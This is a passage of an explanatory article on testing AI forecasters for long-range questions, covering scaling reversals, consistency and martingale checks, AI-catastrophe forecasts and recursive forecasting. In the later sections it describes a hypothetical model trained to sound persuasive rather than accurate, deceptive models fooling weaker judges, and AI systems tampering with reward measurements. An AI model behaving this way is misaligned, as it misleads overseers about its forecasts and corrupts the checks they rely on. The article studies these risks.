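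In the Freeciv games, growth often reversed. A civilization's treasury fell more than 40% from its peak in 91% of games, and its territory, population and number of cities each declined in 35% to 48%. More capable models did worse on all four of these measures at turn 270. They did slightly better on the number of technologies, which can't fall, and on the overall score, which rarely falls for long.

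### Epidemics, house prices and influenza

A game has many peculiarities, so Merrill and colleagues repeated the test on simulated epidemics. Each of 50 series grew exponentially until a public health measure brought infections down. The researchers gave the models 60 days of growth as a plain list of numbers and had them forecast up to 210 days ahead. As a control, they used series that grew linearly and then dropped in the same way. They also tested the models on real data. In the table, a negative correlation means that more capable models had worse CRPS.

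| Series | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics, exponential growth then a fall | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth then a fall | +0.61 |
| US measles, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| US measles, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| COVID-19 in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| US house prices from the end of 2005, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| Hyperinflation, 12 episodes | −0.59 |
| Recent US influenza | +0.14 (not significant) |

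Comparing the first two rows suggests that a fall causes the problem only if the growth before it was accelerating. Merrill and colleagues didn't test accelerating growth that continues, where a high upper end should help.

The measles result is the most convincing of those from real data. The researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because they knew that growth had ended, so those series can't show how often the problem would arise in practice. For measles, they used every combination of state and season from 1928 to 1962 with adequate data, 1,339 in all. To check whether the effect is common to all disease data, they also tested influenza, which grows less explosively, and found no reversal. An older influenza data set gave +0.22, but it had only seven models, too few to show much.

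In the measles data, 79% of outcomes at 16 weeks were above the models' 90% quantile, when only 10% should have been. Most forecasts were therefore too low, and the more capable models were closer to being calibrated because their upper quantiles were higher. Their average scores were still worse because they occasionally overshot by enormous amounts. Three models had an average error of more than 100,000 cases, while some of the best had about 400. The utility would therefore do better to compare each upper quantile with a physical limit, such as the most water its pipes can carry, than to lower every forecast.

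Larger model size and the training that turns a raw model into an assistant both seem to contribute to forecasting errors. Merrill and colleagues compared two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, each before and after that training. At the longest lead time, the training made the error at least ten times larger on 41% of the simulated epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger.

### What naming the subject changes

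In the main versions of these tests, the models received only numbers, but a real user would tell them what the numbers described. When Merrill and colleagues named the country and the start date of the COVID-19 series, the correlation went from −0.49 to +0.39, so more capable models again did better. For house prices, the correlation rose from clearly negative to slightly positive. For measles, adding one sentence saying that the numbers described a communicable disease moved the correlation from −0.50 to −0.08 at 20 weeks.

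Naming the subject made no difference for hyperinflation, even though the models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 direct questions. When forecasting Brazilian prices from the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilise them but still extended the trend. Its middle estimate was about seven million times too high. A general warning that the trend might not continue didn't help with hyperinflation or COVID-19 either.

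Naming the subject also brings back leakage. A model that identifies the period as spring 2020 may draw on training data about how the pandemic went, which could explain some of the improvement on COVID-19. Researchers sometimes hide names in backtests for this reason, as He and colleagues note for company news. But hiding them also withholds knowledge that a forecaster would legitimately have. A utility that removed all names from its regional records would test its system under the conditions in which capable models did worst.

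### A larger test without the reversal

In November 2026, a larger study with the same title, Lee, Merrill and colleagues' *ForecastBench-Sim*, tested 24 models, many of them newer. In the new Freeciv test, more capable models gave better numerical forecasts at every lead time, with an overall correlation of +0.59.

This doesn't show that the earlier result was a fluke, because the models, the questions and the scaling of the errors all changed. The new numerical questions leave out the treasury, which had collapsed most often and produced the strongest reversal. When Merrill and colleagues left it out themselves, the correlation at turn 270 for the remaining quantities that often fell was −0.26 and no longer significant. The new games also stop at turn 210, although the earlier correlation was already −0.36 by then. The reversal may therefore depend on how often growth breaks in the quantities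 chosen for the questions. Until someone runs the new models on the old questions, the utility has no good reason to prefer a weaker model, but it shouldn't assume that the most capable one is best for ten-year quantities.

The new version also gets around the problem that a single outcome says little about a probability. The computer replays each frozen game 1,000 times with different random events. If a war breaks out in 200 of them, its true chance is about 20%, and a forecast of 30% is off by ten points. (Replaying with one decision changed can test plans as well.)

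By this measure, the models did worse than very simple methods. One baseline took the current value of a quantity and added the changes seen in other games. Its error on the numerical Freeciv questions was 0.070, against 0.402 for the best model. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the baseline used later turns of other games, which the models did not have. But the invented utility has records from comparable regions, so it could calculate the same kind of baseline and also give those records to its AI system.

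In a simulated epidemic, 17 of the 24 models did worse than standard textbook equations that used only figures from the report the models were given. The models did better in a version of the city-building game SimCity, where 17 beat the base rate on yes-or-no questions about events up to ten game years ahead.

Both studies found that the models' upper quantiles were too low on average. In Freeciv, 56% of outcomes 150 turns ahead were above the models' 75% quantile, when at most 25% should have been. For measles 20 weeks ahead, 82% were above it. The models also overestimated the chance of rare disasters in the city game. Their average estimate was between 5% and 30%, depending on the model, while the true average was 1.5%. Some of that gap comes from selection, because the researchers had picked events with a true chance of 5% or less, but more capable models overestimated less.

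It is unclear how far these results carry over to real forecasts. The models' ranking across all the simulations correlated strongly with their ranking on Metaculus's leaderboard (0.90) but only weakly with their ranking on ForecastBench (0.37). Much of this may reflect general capability, because once Lee and colleagues adjusted for it, no remaining correlation was clearly different from zero. The models also saw only a summary of each game, so some of their errors may have been unavoidable. Freeciv's computer players follow fixed rules for the whole game, whereas a real region can get a new government, new farming subsidies or a river treaty over ten years.

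## Checks that need no outcome

The managers of the invented utility can also test their AI system this week, without any outcomes, real or simulated. They can check whether its forecasts are consistent with each other, whether it revises them sensibly, and whether it responds to evidence. Failing one of these checks badly shows that the system has a fault, whatever happens in the next ten years, but a system that passes them all may still be a poor forecaster.

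Passing a check can mean little. Forecaster A gave every region a 20% chance of a shortage. If A answers every related question with a base rate from the same records, A's answers will never contradict each other. A also never revises a forecast for a bad reason, because A never revises forecasts. Only the evidence check would catch A, who would still say 20% after reading that a region's largest dam had cracked.

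Lorenz and Fritz (2026) acknowledge this limit in *Scalable Delphi*. They used AI systems to estimate risks that nobody can observe directly, such as the chance that a certain kind of cyberattack succeeds. They therefore chose tests that any reliable estimator must pass and treated failure as disqualifying.

### Adding up risk over the years

The easiest forecasts to compare are those for the same event over different periods. Let $f$ be the chance that the event happens in a given year if it hasn't happened yet. If $f$ stays the same, the chance of getting through $T$ years without the event is $(1-f)^T$, so the chance that it happens at least once is

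$$1-(1-f)^T.$$

A risk of 1% a year comes to 63.4% over a century. Adding the yearly risks gives 100%, which is too high because it counts a century with two events twice.

The formula can also convert a ten-year risk into an annual one. The invented utility's 30% over ten years equals 3.5% a year. If the managers ask separately about next year and the system forecasts 8%, the ten-year risk at that rate would be 57%. Both forecasts can be right only if the risk drops to about 3% a year afterwards, perhaps because a new pipeline opens. If the system's explanation includes no such change, at least one of the forecasts is wrong.

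The yearly figure must be the chance of a *first* shortage. If 5% of past years had shortages, the formula gives a 40% chance of a shortage over ten years. But dry years often come in runs, so fewer decades contain a shortage and 40% is too high.

### Forecasts of AI catastrophe up to 2100

Anyone can try this check on a published set of long-range AI forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard on which four leading models estimate the risk of various disasters. At the September launch, the models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that the forecasts run weekly, with each model doing its own web research and giving a short rationale.

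The main question is whether AI will cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The table shows the median of the four models' answers and, for comparison, the median answers experts gave to a similar question in May and June 2026. The yearly risks are calculated from those figures. Each covers the time since the date in the row above or, for the first row, since the date of the forecast.

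| By the end of | AI models | Risk per year | Experts | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.11% | 0.3% | 0.07% |
| 2050 | 6% | 0.29% | 2% | 0.09% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 0.14% | 5% | 0.06% |

For example, in the models' forecasts, humanity has a 99.53% chance of avoiding such a catastrophe through 2030 and a 94% chance of avoiding one through 2050. Dividing the second by the first gives 94.44% for the 20 years in between. The twentieth root of that is 99.71%, which leaves a risk of 0.29% a year.

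The models also estimate the risk within 12 months at 0.01%. To reach 0.47% by the end of 2030, the annual risk must then rise to about 0.14%. Together, the four figures imply that the annual risk rises fourteenfold from late 2027, doubles after 2030 and halves after 2050. The experts' figures imply a much steadier annual risk.

One natural explanation for the peak is that very powerful AI might arrive in the 2030s or 2040s, and people who get through that period might have learned to control it. The yearly risk can also fall without the world becoming any safer. Suppose there is a 14.5% chance that AI carries a 2.4% risk of catastrophe every year from 2031 on, and an 85.5% chance that it carries none. With the same 0.47% risk before then, the total risk is 6.0% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, which matches the dashboard. The average yearly risk falls because each year without a catastrophe makes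 it more likely that AI is harmless. The two explanations have different implications for safety work after 2050, and one would have to read the models' rationales to find out which one the forecasts rest on, because the probabilities alone can't show it.

A catastrophe from any cause must be at least as likely as one caused by AI, so a second check compares the models' forecasts for the two. The models pass. They put the risk from any cause at 0.04% within 12 months, 1.1% by 2030, 8.5% by 2050 and 19% by 2100. Subtracting the AI figures leaves a non-AI risk of 0.03% in the first year, but about 0.18% a year from then to the end of 2030. It is hard to see why nuclear war or a natural pandemic would become six times as likely after next September. Some of the jump may come from rounding and some from the wording, since a pandemic that began next summer might not have killed a tenth of humanity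 by September. The rest suggests that the models' short-range and long-range forecasts are somewhat inconsistent.

That conclusion has to be tentative, because the dashboard shows medians, and the medians of coherent forecasts may not be coherent. Suppose three systems forecast whether the invented utility's region will have no ban, a short ban or a long one. The first gives 70%, 20% and 10%, the second 30%, 60% and 10%, and the third 40%, 10% and 50%. Each forecast adds up to 100%, but the medians are 40%, 20% and 10%, which add up to 70%.

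Medians can also create a trend that no forecaster predicted. Suppose two systems put the risk of a shortage at a constant 5% a year and two others put it at a constant 1%. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so the medians are 25% over ten years and 41% over twenty. These imply that the yearly risk falls from 2.8% in the first decade to 2.4% in the second, although all four systems forecast a constant risk. So the utility should run these checks on each system's own forecasts before combining them.

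For 2050, the estimates from AIRO's four models range from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Since the middle two average 6% and neither can be above 7.5%, both are at least 4.5%. Three of the estimates are therefore fairly close together, while Opus 5's is nearer to the experts' 2%. All four models come from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and may have drawn on the same articles, so agreement among three of them is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent people.

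The experts' estimates depend heavily on how fast AI improves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the risk by 2050 at 1% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The models' estimate of 6% is higher than both, even though it doesn't assume rapid progress.

The Forecasting Research Institute says that the models' parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench gives "some basis" for trusting their forecasts, and it presents AIRO as a supplement to asking people. This modest wording is appropriate because the questions on which the models matched superforecasters resolved within weeks and mostly had close precedents, whereas an AI catastrophe has none. But the experts have no record on such questions either, so their lower estimates don't show that the models are wrong.

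### Asking related questions

The same approach works for any set of logically connected questions. The chance of a shortage and the chance of no shortage must add up to 100%, and rewording a question shouldn't change the answer. Suppose the invented utility's system gives a 40% chance of a severe drought, a 60% chance of a shortage if the drought happens, and a 10% chance of a shortage if it doesn't. Its overall estimate for a shortage must then be 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%.

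AIRO's models have to satisfy a similar rule. Each model forecasts the risk of catastrophe if the best AI system's score on a capability index is above the model's median forecast for that score, and the risk if it is below. Each case has a 50% chance by definition, so the two risks must average to the model's overall risk forecast.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) automated ten checks of this kind in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They measured how bad a contradiction is by treating the probabilities as prices and calculating how much a bettor could be sure to win. If a system gives a 30% chance of a shortage and an 80% chance of no shortage, a bettor can sell it two tickets, one for 30p that pays £1 if there is a shortage and one for 80p that pays £1 if there isn't. The bettor collects £1.10, pays out £1 whatever happens and keeps 10p.

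Their actual measure uses a betting market in which prices near 0% or 100% are harder to move, so an error there counts for more. Answers of 50% to a question and 60% to its opposite score about 0.01, the level they chose for a failed check. Answers of 89% and 1% score nearly 0.06, although both pairs add up to ten points away from 100%. This weighting suits forecasts of disasters, where the difference between 1% and 11% matters a great deal.

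Paleka and colleagues ran eight models from 2024, with and without step-by-step reasoning, on questions from forecasting sites and from news articles. All the questions had settled, so the researchers could also test whether less consistent forecasters had worse Brier scores. A correlation of 1 between inconsistency and Brier score would mean that the check ranks forecasters almost as well as the outcomes do. The table shows five of the checks and how often OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed each one on the forecasting-site questions.

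| What must hold | o1-mini failed | Correlation with Brier score, forecasting sites | Correlation with Brier score, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" and "no" add up to 100% | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording changes nothing | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| An event is no likelier than something it implies | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Chance of P × chance of Q given P = chance of both | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Forecasts with and without an event average to the overall forecast | 47% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

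The check on conditional probabilities was the most useful of these. It predicted the models' Brier scores better than their error rates on a general knowledge exam did, which had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with those scores. This may be because the check is hard to pass without thinking. A forecaster who says 50% to everything passes the first, second and last checks in the table but fails this one, because half of 50% is 25%, not 50%. But Paleka and colleagues tested only a handful of forecasters, and the best of ten checks will look good partly by luck. Better models also tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which would produce a correlation even if consistency itself meant little.

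They then tried to improve a forecaster by making it consistent. Their program asked GPT-4o mini several related questions and adjusted its answers until the bettor's profit disappeared. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but didn't reliably make them more consistent on other checks or more accurate. Training for accuracy seems to work better. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on about 52,000 forecasting questions from news articles, rewarding it for accurate answers and honest probabilities. Its consistency on long-range questions also improved greatly. Consistency is therefore more informative when the system hasn't been trained to pass the checks, so the utility should ask its supplier whether it has been.

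Paleka and colleagues also wrote 3,000 checks based on 900 questions that settle by 2028, to compare forecasters before anyone knows the answers. They expect the link between consistency and accuracy to hold at longer lead times and for more capable models. That is plausible, but all their evidence comes from questions that settled within a few months.

### How a forecast should change

If the managers ask the same question every January, they can also examine how the system's forecasts change. If the forecasts rise in most regions every year, the managers could eventually predict the next rise. The system could have predicted it too, and should already have given the higher figure. A good forecast can go up or down, but the average of its possible next values, weighted by probability, must equal its current value. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a *martingale*.

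The rule is easy to misapply to long-range questions. At a steady 3.5% a year, the invented utility's ten-year forecast should fall from 30% to 27.5% if the first year passes without a shortage, and to about 16% after five such years, because less time remains. This fall is consistent with the rule because there was also a 3.5% chance that the first year would bring a shortage and take the forecast to 100%, and 0.035 × 100% + 0.965 × 27.5% = 30%. The managers have to keep settled questions in the sample, because if they examined only the regions that hadn't had a shortage yet, a good system would seem to drift downwards.

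In *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, Wilkinson and Ferro (2026) proved that a series of forecasts for the same event is calibrated at every step if it is a martingale and its last forecast is calibrated, given the forecasts before it. Checking the second condition requires outcomes. A forecaster who says 90% every January for a region with a 20% risk meets the first condition, because a constant forecast is a martingale, but fails the second.

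They also developed the first statistical test of such series for forecasts of amounts, such as months of restrictions. It extends the usual check that outcomes land equally often in every tenth of the forecast distribution. If the revisions are sound, a number drawn at random from next year's forecast is equally likely to land in any tenth of this year's forecast. Later forecasts can therefore stand in for outcomes to some extent.

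### Too much movement or too little

For yes-or-no questions there is a simpler measure. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, compare how much a forecast moves with how much certainty it gains. They measure movement by squaring each revision and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty by $p(1-p)$, which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster who starts at $p_0$ and ends at $p_T$, the two must match on average:

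$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(p_{t+1}-p_t)^2\Big]=\mathbb{E}\big[p_0(1-p_0)-p_T(1-p_T)\big].$$

For a single revision, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty simplifies to $(2p_t-1)(p_t-p_{t+1})$. The forecaster knows the first factor before the revision, and the second averages zero because the forecast is a martingale. The product therefore averages zero, and so does the sum over all revisions.

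Suppose the invented system's forecasts for one region are 0.30, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.25 in four successive years. The revisions are −0.10, +0.15 and −0.10, so the movement is 0.01 + 0.0225 + 0.01 = 0.0425. Uncertainty fell from 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 to 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, a reduction of 0.0225. The excess movement is 0.0425 − 0.0225 = 0.02, which means the forecast moved almost twice as much as the reduction in uncertainty would justify.

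That result for one region means almost nothing. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of someone who watches two coin tosses and keeps revising the chance of two heads, starting from 25%. If the tosses are heads and then tails, the belief goes from 25% to 50% to 0%, for a movement of 0.3125. If the first toss is tails, it goes straight to 0%, for a movement of 0.0625. Both paths are rational, though the first moves much more than the expected 0.1875 and the second much less. Only the average over all four possible results has to equal 0.1875.

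Their rule of thumb is to use the test only on data with a total movement of at least 3. At 0.0425 per region, the utility would need about 70 regions like this one, and more if a single drought changed many of the forecasts at once. Rare events need far more questions, because a question's expected movement from start to settlement equals its initial uncertainty. A question that starts at AIRO's 0.47% adds less than 0.005, so it would take about 640 independent questions like that to reach 3.

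AI systems complicate this check because their answers vary from run to run. If the invented system's answers vary randomly with a standard deviation of five percentage points, this variation adds an average of 0.005 of movement per revision even when there is no news. Over three revisions it adds 0.015, three quarters of the excess in the example. The managers should average many runs each January before they conclude that the system overreacts to news. They should also keep the same version of the system, or run both versions when they switch, because differences between versions aren't responses to news either.

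Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events from 2011 to 2014. On average the forecasts moved 20% more than they should have, and people who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. Overreacting to news or neglecting base rates causes too much movement, while underreacting or clinging to one's first opinion causes too little. Prices on a large sports betting market moved about as much as they should have, once the researchers removed very rapid changes. The test can't detect predictable moves from 50%, where $2p_t-1$ is zero, so it would pass a forecaster who always started at 50% and always moved to 75%.

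### Revisions by language models

In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models revise their opinions in predictable ways. They compared a model's opinion at the start of its answer with its opinion at the end, after it had reasoned through the question or debated a copy of itself. A second model measured each opinion by rating how strongly the text favoured "yes". The score is the slope of a line relating the change in opinion to the starting opinion, and a rational reasoner should get zero. With a slope of 0.1, a model that started at 80% would on average move its forecast six points further toward "yes" than one that started at 20%.

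The slopes were mostly positive, so the models tended to become more confident in their initial views as they reasoned. This happened across several model families, including when the researchers asked for critical thinking. The effect was among the strongest on forecasting questions. Models with higher scores on this measure also had worse Brier scores on questions with known answers, which suggests that the measure detects a real fault.

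This is roughly the opposite of what Augenblick and Rabin found in people. A model that starts above 50% and moves higher gains more certainty than its movement justifies, whereas the human forecasters moved too much. The situations differ, though, because the people were following events for months and the models were mostly reasoning about information they already had. We still need a test in which models answer the same questions repeatedly as news comes in. AIRO's weekly forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100 could supply some of the data, but its "within 12 months" forecasts can't, since that deadline moves every week.

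The utility has reason to be wary of long explanations. A system that reaches 10% after two pages of reasoning may have started near 15% and found only arguments that supported its starting estimate. Asking one copy of the system to argue for a shortage and another to argue against it would show how much the answer depends on where the reasoning starts.

### Responding to evidence

A forecast should change when important evidence changes. Lorenz and Fritz tested this with an automated version of the *Delphi method*. In this method, experts independently give estimates and reasons, a mediator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates. A study with three rounds usually takes three to four months. In the automated version, a language model plays the mediator and all the experts, each with a different professional background.

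Lorenz and Fritz couldn't check estimates of the risks they cared about against known answers, so they first tested estimates of known results, the success rates of various AI agents on three public cybersecurity benchmarks. They hid one agent's result and had five simulated experts estimate it from the other results, then repeated this with the names of the agents and the benchmark removed. The table shows the errors for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1.

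| Benchmark | Correlation, names hidden | Correlation, full information | Average error, in points | Error from guessing the other agents' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.30 | 0.71 | 5.7 and 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | −0.22 | 0.97 | 4.5 and 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | −0.40 | 0.92 | 5.6 and 4.9 | 16.7 |

Full information helped a great deal. The negative correlations can arise because leaving out a strong agent lowers the average of the rest. Simulated experts who knew nothing and guessed near that average would give strong agents low estimates. Without evidence, the system behaved much like forecaster A.

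Lorenz and Fritz report correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 for the two models. The BountyBench correlations are higher than the 0.71 in the table because they also count differences between types of task, which are easier to predict. The results are impressive, but the task was mostly to place an agent among others whose results were visible. On CyberGym, calibration was worst when the hidden agent was better than all the visible ones, so the system had to extrapolate. A ten-year forecast is nearly all extrapolation. The test also used a single round of estimates, so it doesn't show whether discussion between the simulated experts helps.

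The system was much worse at judging its own uncertainty. Each simulated expert gave a plausible range with its estimate, but the truth fell inside that range only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. A manager who read these as 90% ranges would find the truth outside them far too often. Discussion made the experts agree more without making them better informed. On one set of questions, simulated experts running on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 points before the discussion and 0.5 after it. Different models playing the same expert still differed by 4.4 points, down from 4.8. The utility would therefore get a better idea of the uncertainty by asking several different models and comparing their answers before any discussion.

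Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies that had used human experts. For the chance that attackers could create malware with an AI system's help, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one human panel's by five percentage points on average, while two human panels differed from each other by almost 17. The largest disagreements came at long lead times and on open-ended counts, such as the number of attackers. In a study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, both models' median for 2050 under strong warming was about 65 millimetres, compared with 120 for the experts. By 2300 the two models differed from each other by a factor of 2.6. Agreement with experts can support a forecast but can't confirm it, because nobody knows who is right. Paying forecasters to agree also has problems.

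In one case, reading the explanations showed why both models had estimated ransom payments well below the figure in their briefing. The briefing listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000, and most of the simulated experts had multiplied the two, although the question was about victims who do pay. After the researchers clarified this, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. Two systems that disagree about the invented utility's shortages may likewise be using different definitions of a shortage.

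The utility can run its own version of the evidence check by changing one fact at a time in its briefing. Faster population growth should raise the forecast, but renaming the utility should not change it. The managers can sometimes check the size of the change as well. If records show that a leakage problem was twice as common in regions that later ran short as in regions that didn't, learning that the utility has this problem should double the odds of a shortage, which raises a 30% forecast to about 46%. A system that jumps to 80% is overreacting, and so is one that raises its ten-year forecast sharply after a single dry month.

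## Rewarding a forecaster before the outcome is known

Consistency checks can reveal faults in the invented utility's AI system, but they can't show whether its training ever rewarded accurate ten-year forecasts. Many developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A developer can score a forecast for next week against what happened, but a person or another model usually has to score a ten-year forecast on the day it is made, by judging whether it looks good.

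In *Recursive forecasting*, a post that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in April 2026, Arun imagines a model called Requiem. It forecasts superbly up to a month ahead because its training scored those forecasts against outcomes, but its training scored longer forecasts by how convincing they looked. When someone asks in August who will win November's election, Requiem gives a more polished answer than its usual dry, hedged ones. The forecast turns out to be wrong, even on intermediate questions that Requiem should have been able to predict. Requiem could have forecast the election well, but its training had taught it to be persuasive at that range. If real models are like this, an excellent record at one month is little evidence of how hard a model tries at ten years.

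There seems to be no direct test of this hypothesis about trained models. Poor long-range forecasts wouldn't confirm it, because skill falls with lead time even for a forecaster who tries equally hard at every range.

Good evidence supports parts of the hypothesis. Models learn what training rewards. For example, Chandak and colleagues found that rewarding only correct answers made their model's probabilities less calibrated. Judges are also easy to fool. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026), language models judged answers from larger models, some of which had instructions to deceive. When the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge's scores were worse than random guessing at identifying honest answers.

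Training on real outcomes removes the need for a judge, at least when questions settle soon. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,120 questions that settled within days or weeks. Its Brier score on 293 Metaculus questions improved from 0.247 to 0.179, better than that of a model seven times its size. They didn't test longer lead times.

Chandak and colleagues found that their forecasting training made long-range answers more consistent, which suggests that short-range training can improve long-range answers. This is the closest thing to evidence against the hypothesis. But more consistent answers aren't necessarily more accurate, and the training, unlike Requiem's, never rewarded long-range answers for looking good.

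The invented utility's managers can check for Requiem's pattern themselves. If the explanation for a ten-year forecast assumes that demand will grow by 5% next year, they can ask the system to forecast next year's growth as a separate question. If it answers 1%, its explanation relied on a growth rate that the system doesn't predict when asked directly.

A reader of Arun's post suggested a more direct remedy: training the model on events that happened after its training text ended, since their outcomes are already known. Ending the training text earlier would allow lead times of several years. This would be the best solution if it worked for ten-year forecasts, but like backtesting, it needs a model that knows nothing of the past decade, and such models are still weak.

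### Scoring a forecast against the next one

Arun's own proposal, *recursive forecasting*, replaces one distant forecast with a chain of short ones. For the election, it works like this:

1. On 7 August, the model predicts what it will say on 7 September about its 7 October forecast.
2. On 7 September, it predicts its 7 October forecast. The developer scores the August answer against this one.
3. On 7 October, it forecasts the election. The developer scores the September answer against this forecast.
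4. On 7 November, the developer scores the October forecast against the result.

The model receives the reward for each answer within about a month. This method is meant for a model that aims only for rewards that arrive soon. Arun calls such a model a *myopic fitness-seeker*. The method wouldn't help with a model that had learned to please its users as an end in itself.

The model can't just agree with itself on an arbitrary number, because its October forecast is scored against the election result. Under a proper scoring rule, it does best in October by giving its honest probability, and in September by predicting that October forecast. Suppose that in September it thinks a candidate has a 60% chance of winning, and that October's polls are equally likely to raise this to 80% or lower it to 40%. An answer of 60% has an expected squared error of 0.04, while 70% has 0.05. By the martingale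 rule, predicting its next forecast therefore amounts to forecasting the election. The same reasoning applies to the August forecast.

The method closely resembles *temporal-difference learning*, a standard form of reinforcement learning that updates an estimate towards a later estimate:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Here $V(s)$ is the forecast in the current situation and $V(s')$ is the forecast in the next one. The immediate reward $r$ is zero until the outcome arrives, the discount $\gamma$ is 1, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. If the invented utility's system forecast 30% last January and forecasts 40% this January, a learning rate of 0.1 would move the earlier forecast to 31%. At the end of the chain, the target is 0% or 100%. Temporal-difference learning teaches a model to predict better, whereas Arun mainly wants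 to draw out ability the model already has. Explaining the scheme to the model might therefore be enough, even before training.

A later forecast can be a better training target than the outcome. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports that models learned better from the prices of busy prediction markets than from final outcomes, which are more affected by chance. But those prices came from people with money at stake, whereas a recursive forecaster trains on its own later forecasts.

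### How a bias grows along the chain

If a model can't predict elections, that weakness adds error to the chain once, at the last forecast. A preference shared by every forecast is worse because its effects add up. Suppose the model has a slight preference for giving high estimates of risk and predicts that its later forecasts will have the same preference. Each forecast then adds its own exaggeration to the one expected in the next.

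Arun models this by adding a small bonus, $b$ times the stated probability $p$, to the expected reward. Write $m$ for the average forecast that the model expects at the next step. Under the Brier score, the model maximises $-(p-m)^2 + bp$ (leaving out a term it can't affect), which gives

$$p = m + \frac{b}{2}.$$

Every step adds the same amount, so the bias grows linearly. The logarithmic score pays the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Under that score the best answer satisfies

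$$p = m + b\,p(1-p).$$

For a small probability this is roughly $m/(1-b)$, so each step multiplies the forecast by the same factor and the bias grows exponentially. In the table, the true risk is 1% and each bonus is set so that the last forecast in the chain is about 2%.

| Steps before the outcome | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 3% | 4% |
| 3 | 4% | 7% |
| 4 | 5% | 13% |
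| 5 | 6% | 21% |

Arun expects training to correct this, because each biased forecast differs from the next one in the same direction. That should work for large biases, but a drift of one percentage point per step would be hard to detect. If real news typically moves forecasts by ten points, detecting the drift reliably would take nearly 800 independent revisions. The Brier score is therefore the safer choice for rare disasters.

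### When the chain can be trusted

This method needs a trustworthy final outcome, since without one the model could predict anything as long as its later forecasts agreed. Arun worries most about AI systems that seize control of the rewards or tamper with the measurements, like a thief who puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the security camera. The invented utility has a more ordinary version of this problem if its own managers decide when to declare a hosepipe ban, because they can postpone one until the question has settled.

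The model must also expect the scoring to happen. If it treats the question as a test with no reward attached, it may go back to writing whatever looks good. Developers can make the promise of scoring credible by building a record of keeping such promises. Rewarding only some of the forecasts might work almost as well as rewarding all of them.

Finally, nobody should use the forecasts as a target to optimise. If the utility trained a planning system to produce plans that the forecaster rates as safe, the planner could learn to influence the measurements instead of preventing shortages. Forecasts that affect their own outcomes are also a problem, as they are for any forecasting method.

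Arun reports no experiment, so for now the case for recursive forecasting is supported only by argument. The scheme would reward the utility's system every January instead of once in 2036. But until a shortage happens or the ten years end, every reward would be based on the system's own later forecasts.

### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Another way to pay forecasters early is to compare them with each other. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) divides skilled forecasters into separate teams and pays each person for predicting the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to look hard for the truth, the best way to match it is to do the same. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people settle on without talking because each expects the others to choose it.

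Answers other than the truth can also be stable, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to change. Karger and colleagues imagine three people estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. It would be stable for all three to answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. But if they all know that one of them always does the serious work, and they expect serious work to lead them all to the same answer, only 500 million is stable.

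Another problem is that a forecaster has no reason to use a fact that the other team won't know. Karger and colleagues therefore recommend large teams. If each of the other team's 50 members has an independent 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%.

The researchers tested the method on 1,284 people. Less than four weeks before 30 June 2021, these people forecast ten quantities for that date, such as the oil price and the temperature in New York. They were randomly assigned to a prize for accuracy, a prize for matching a panel of superforecasters, or a lottery that did not depend on their forecasts. The table shows the median error on a scale where the lottery group's average is zero and lower is better.

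| Group | Error of middle estimate | Error of all five quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prize for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prize for matching the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

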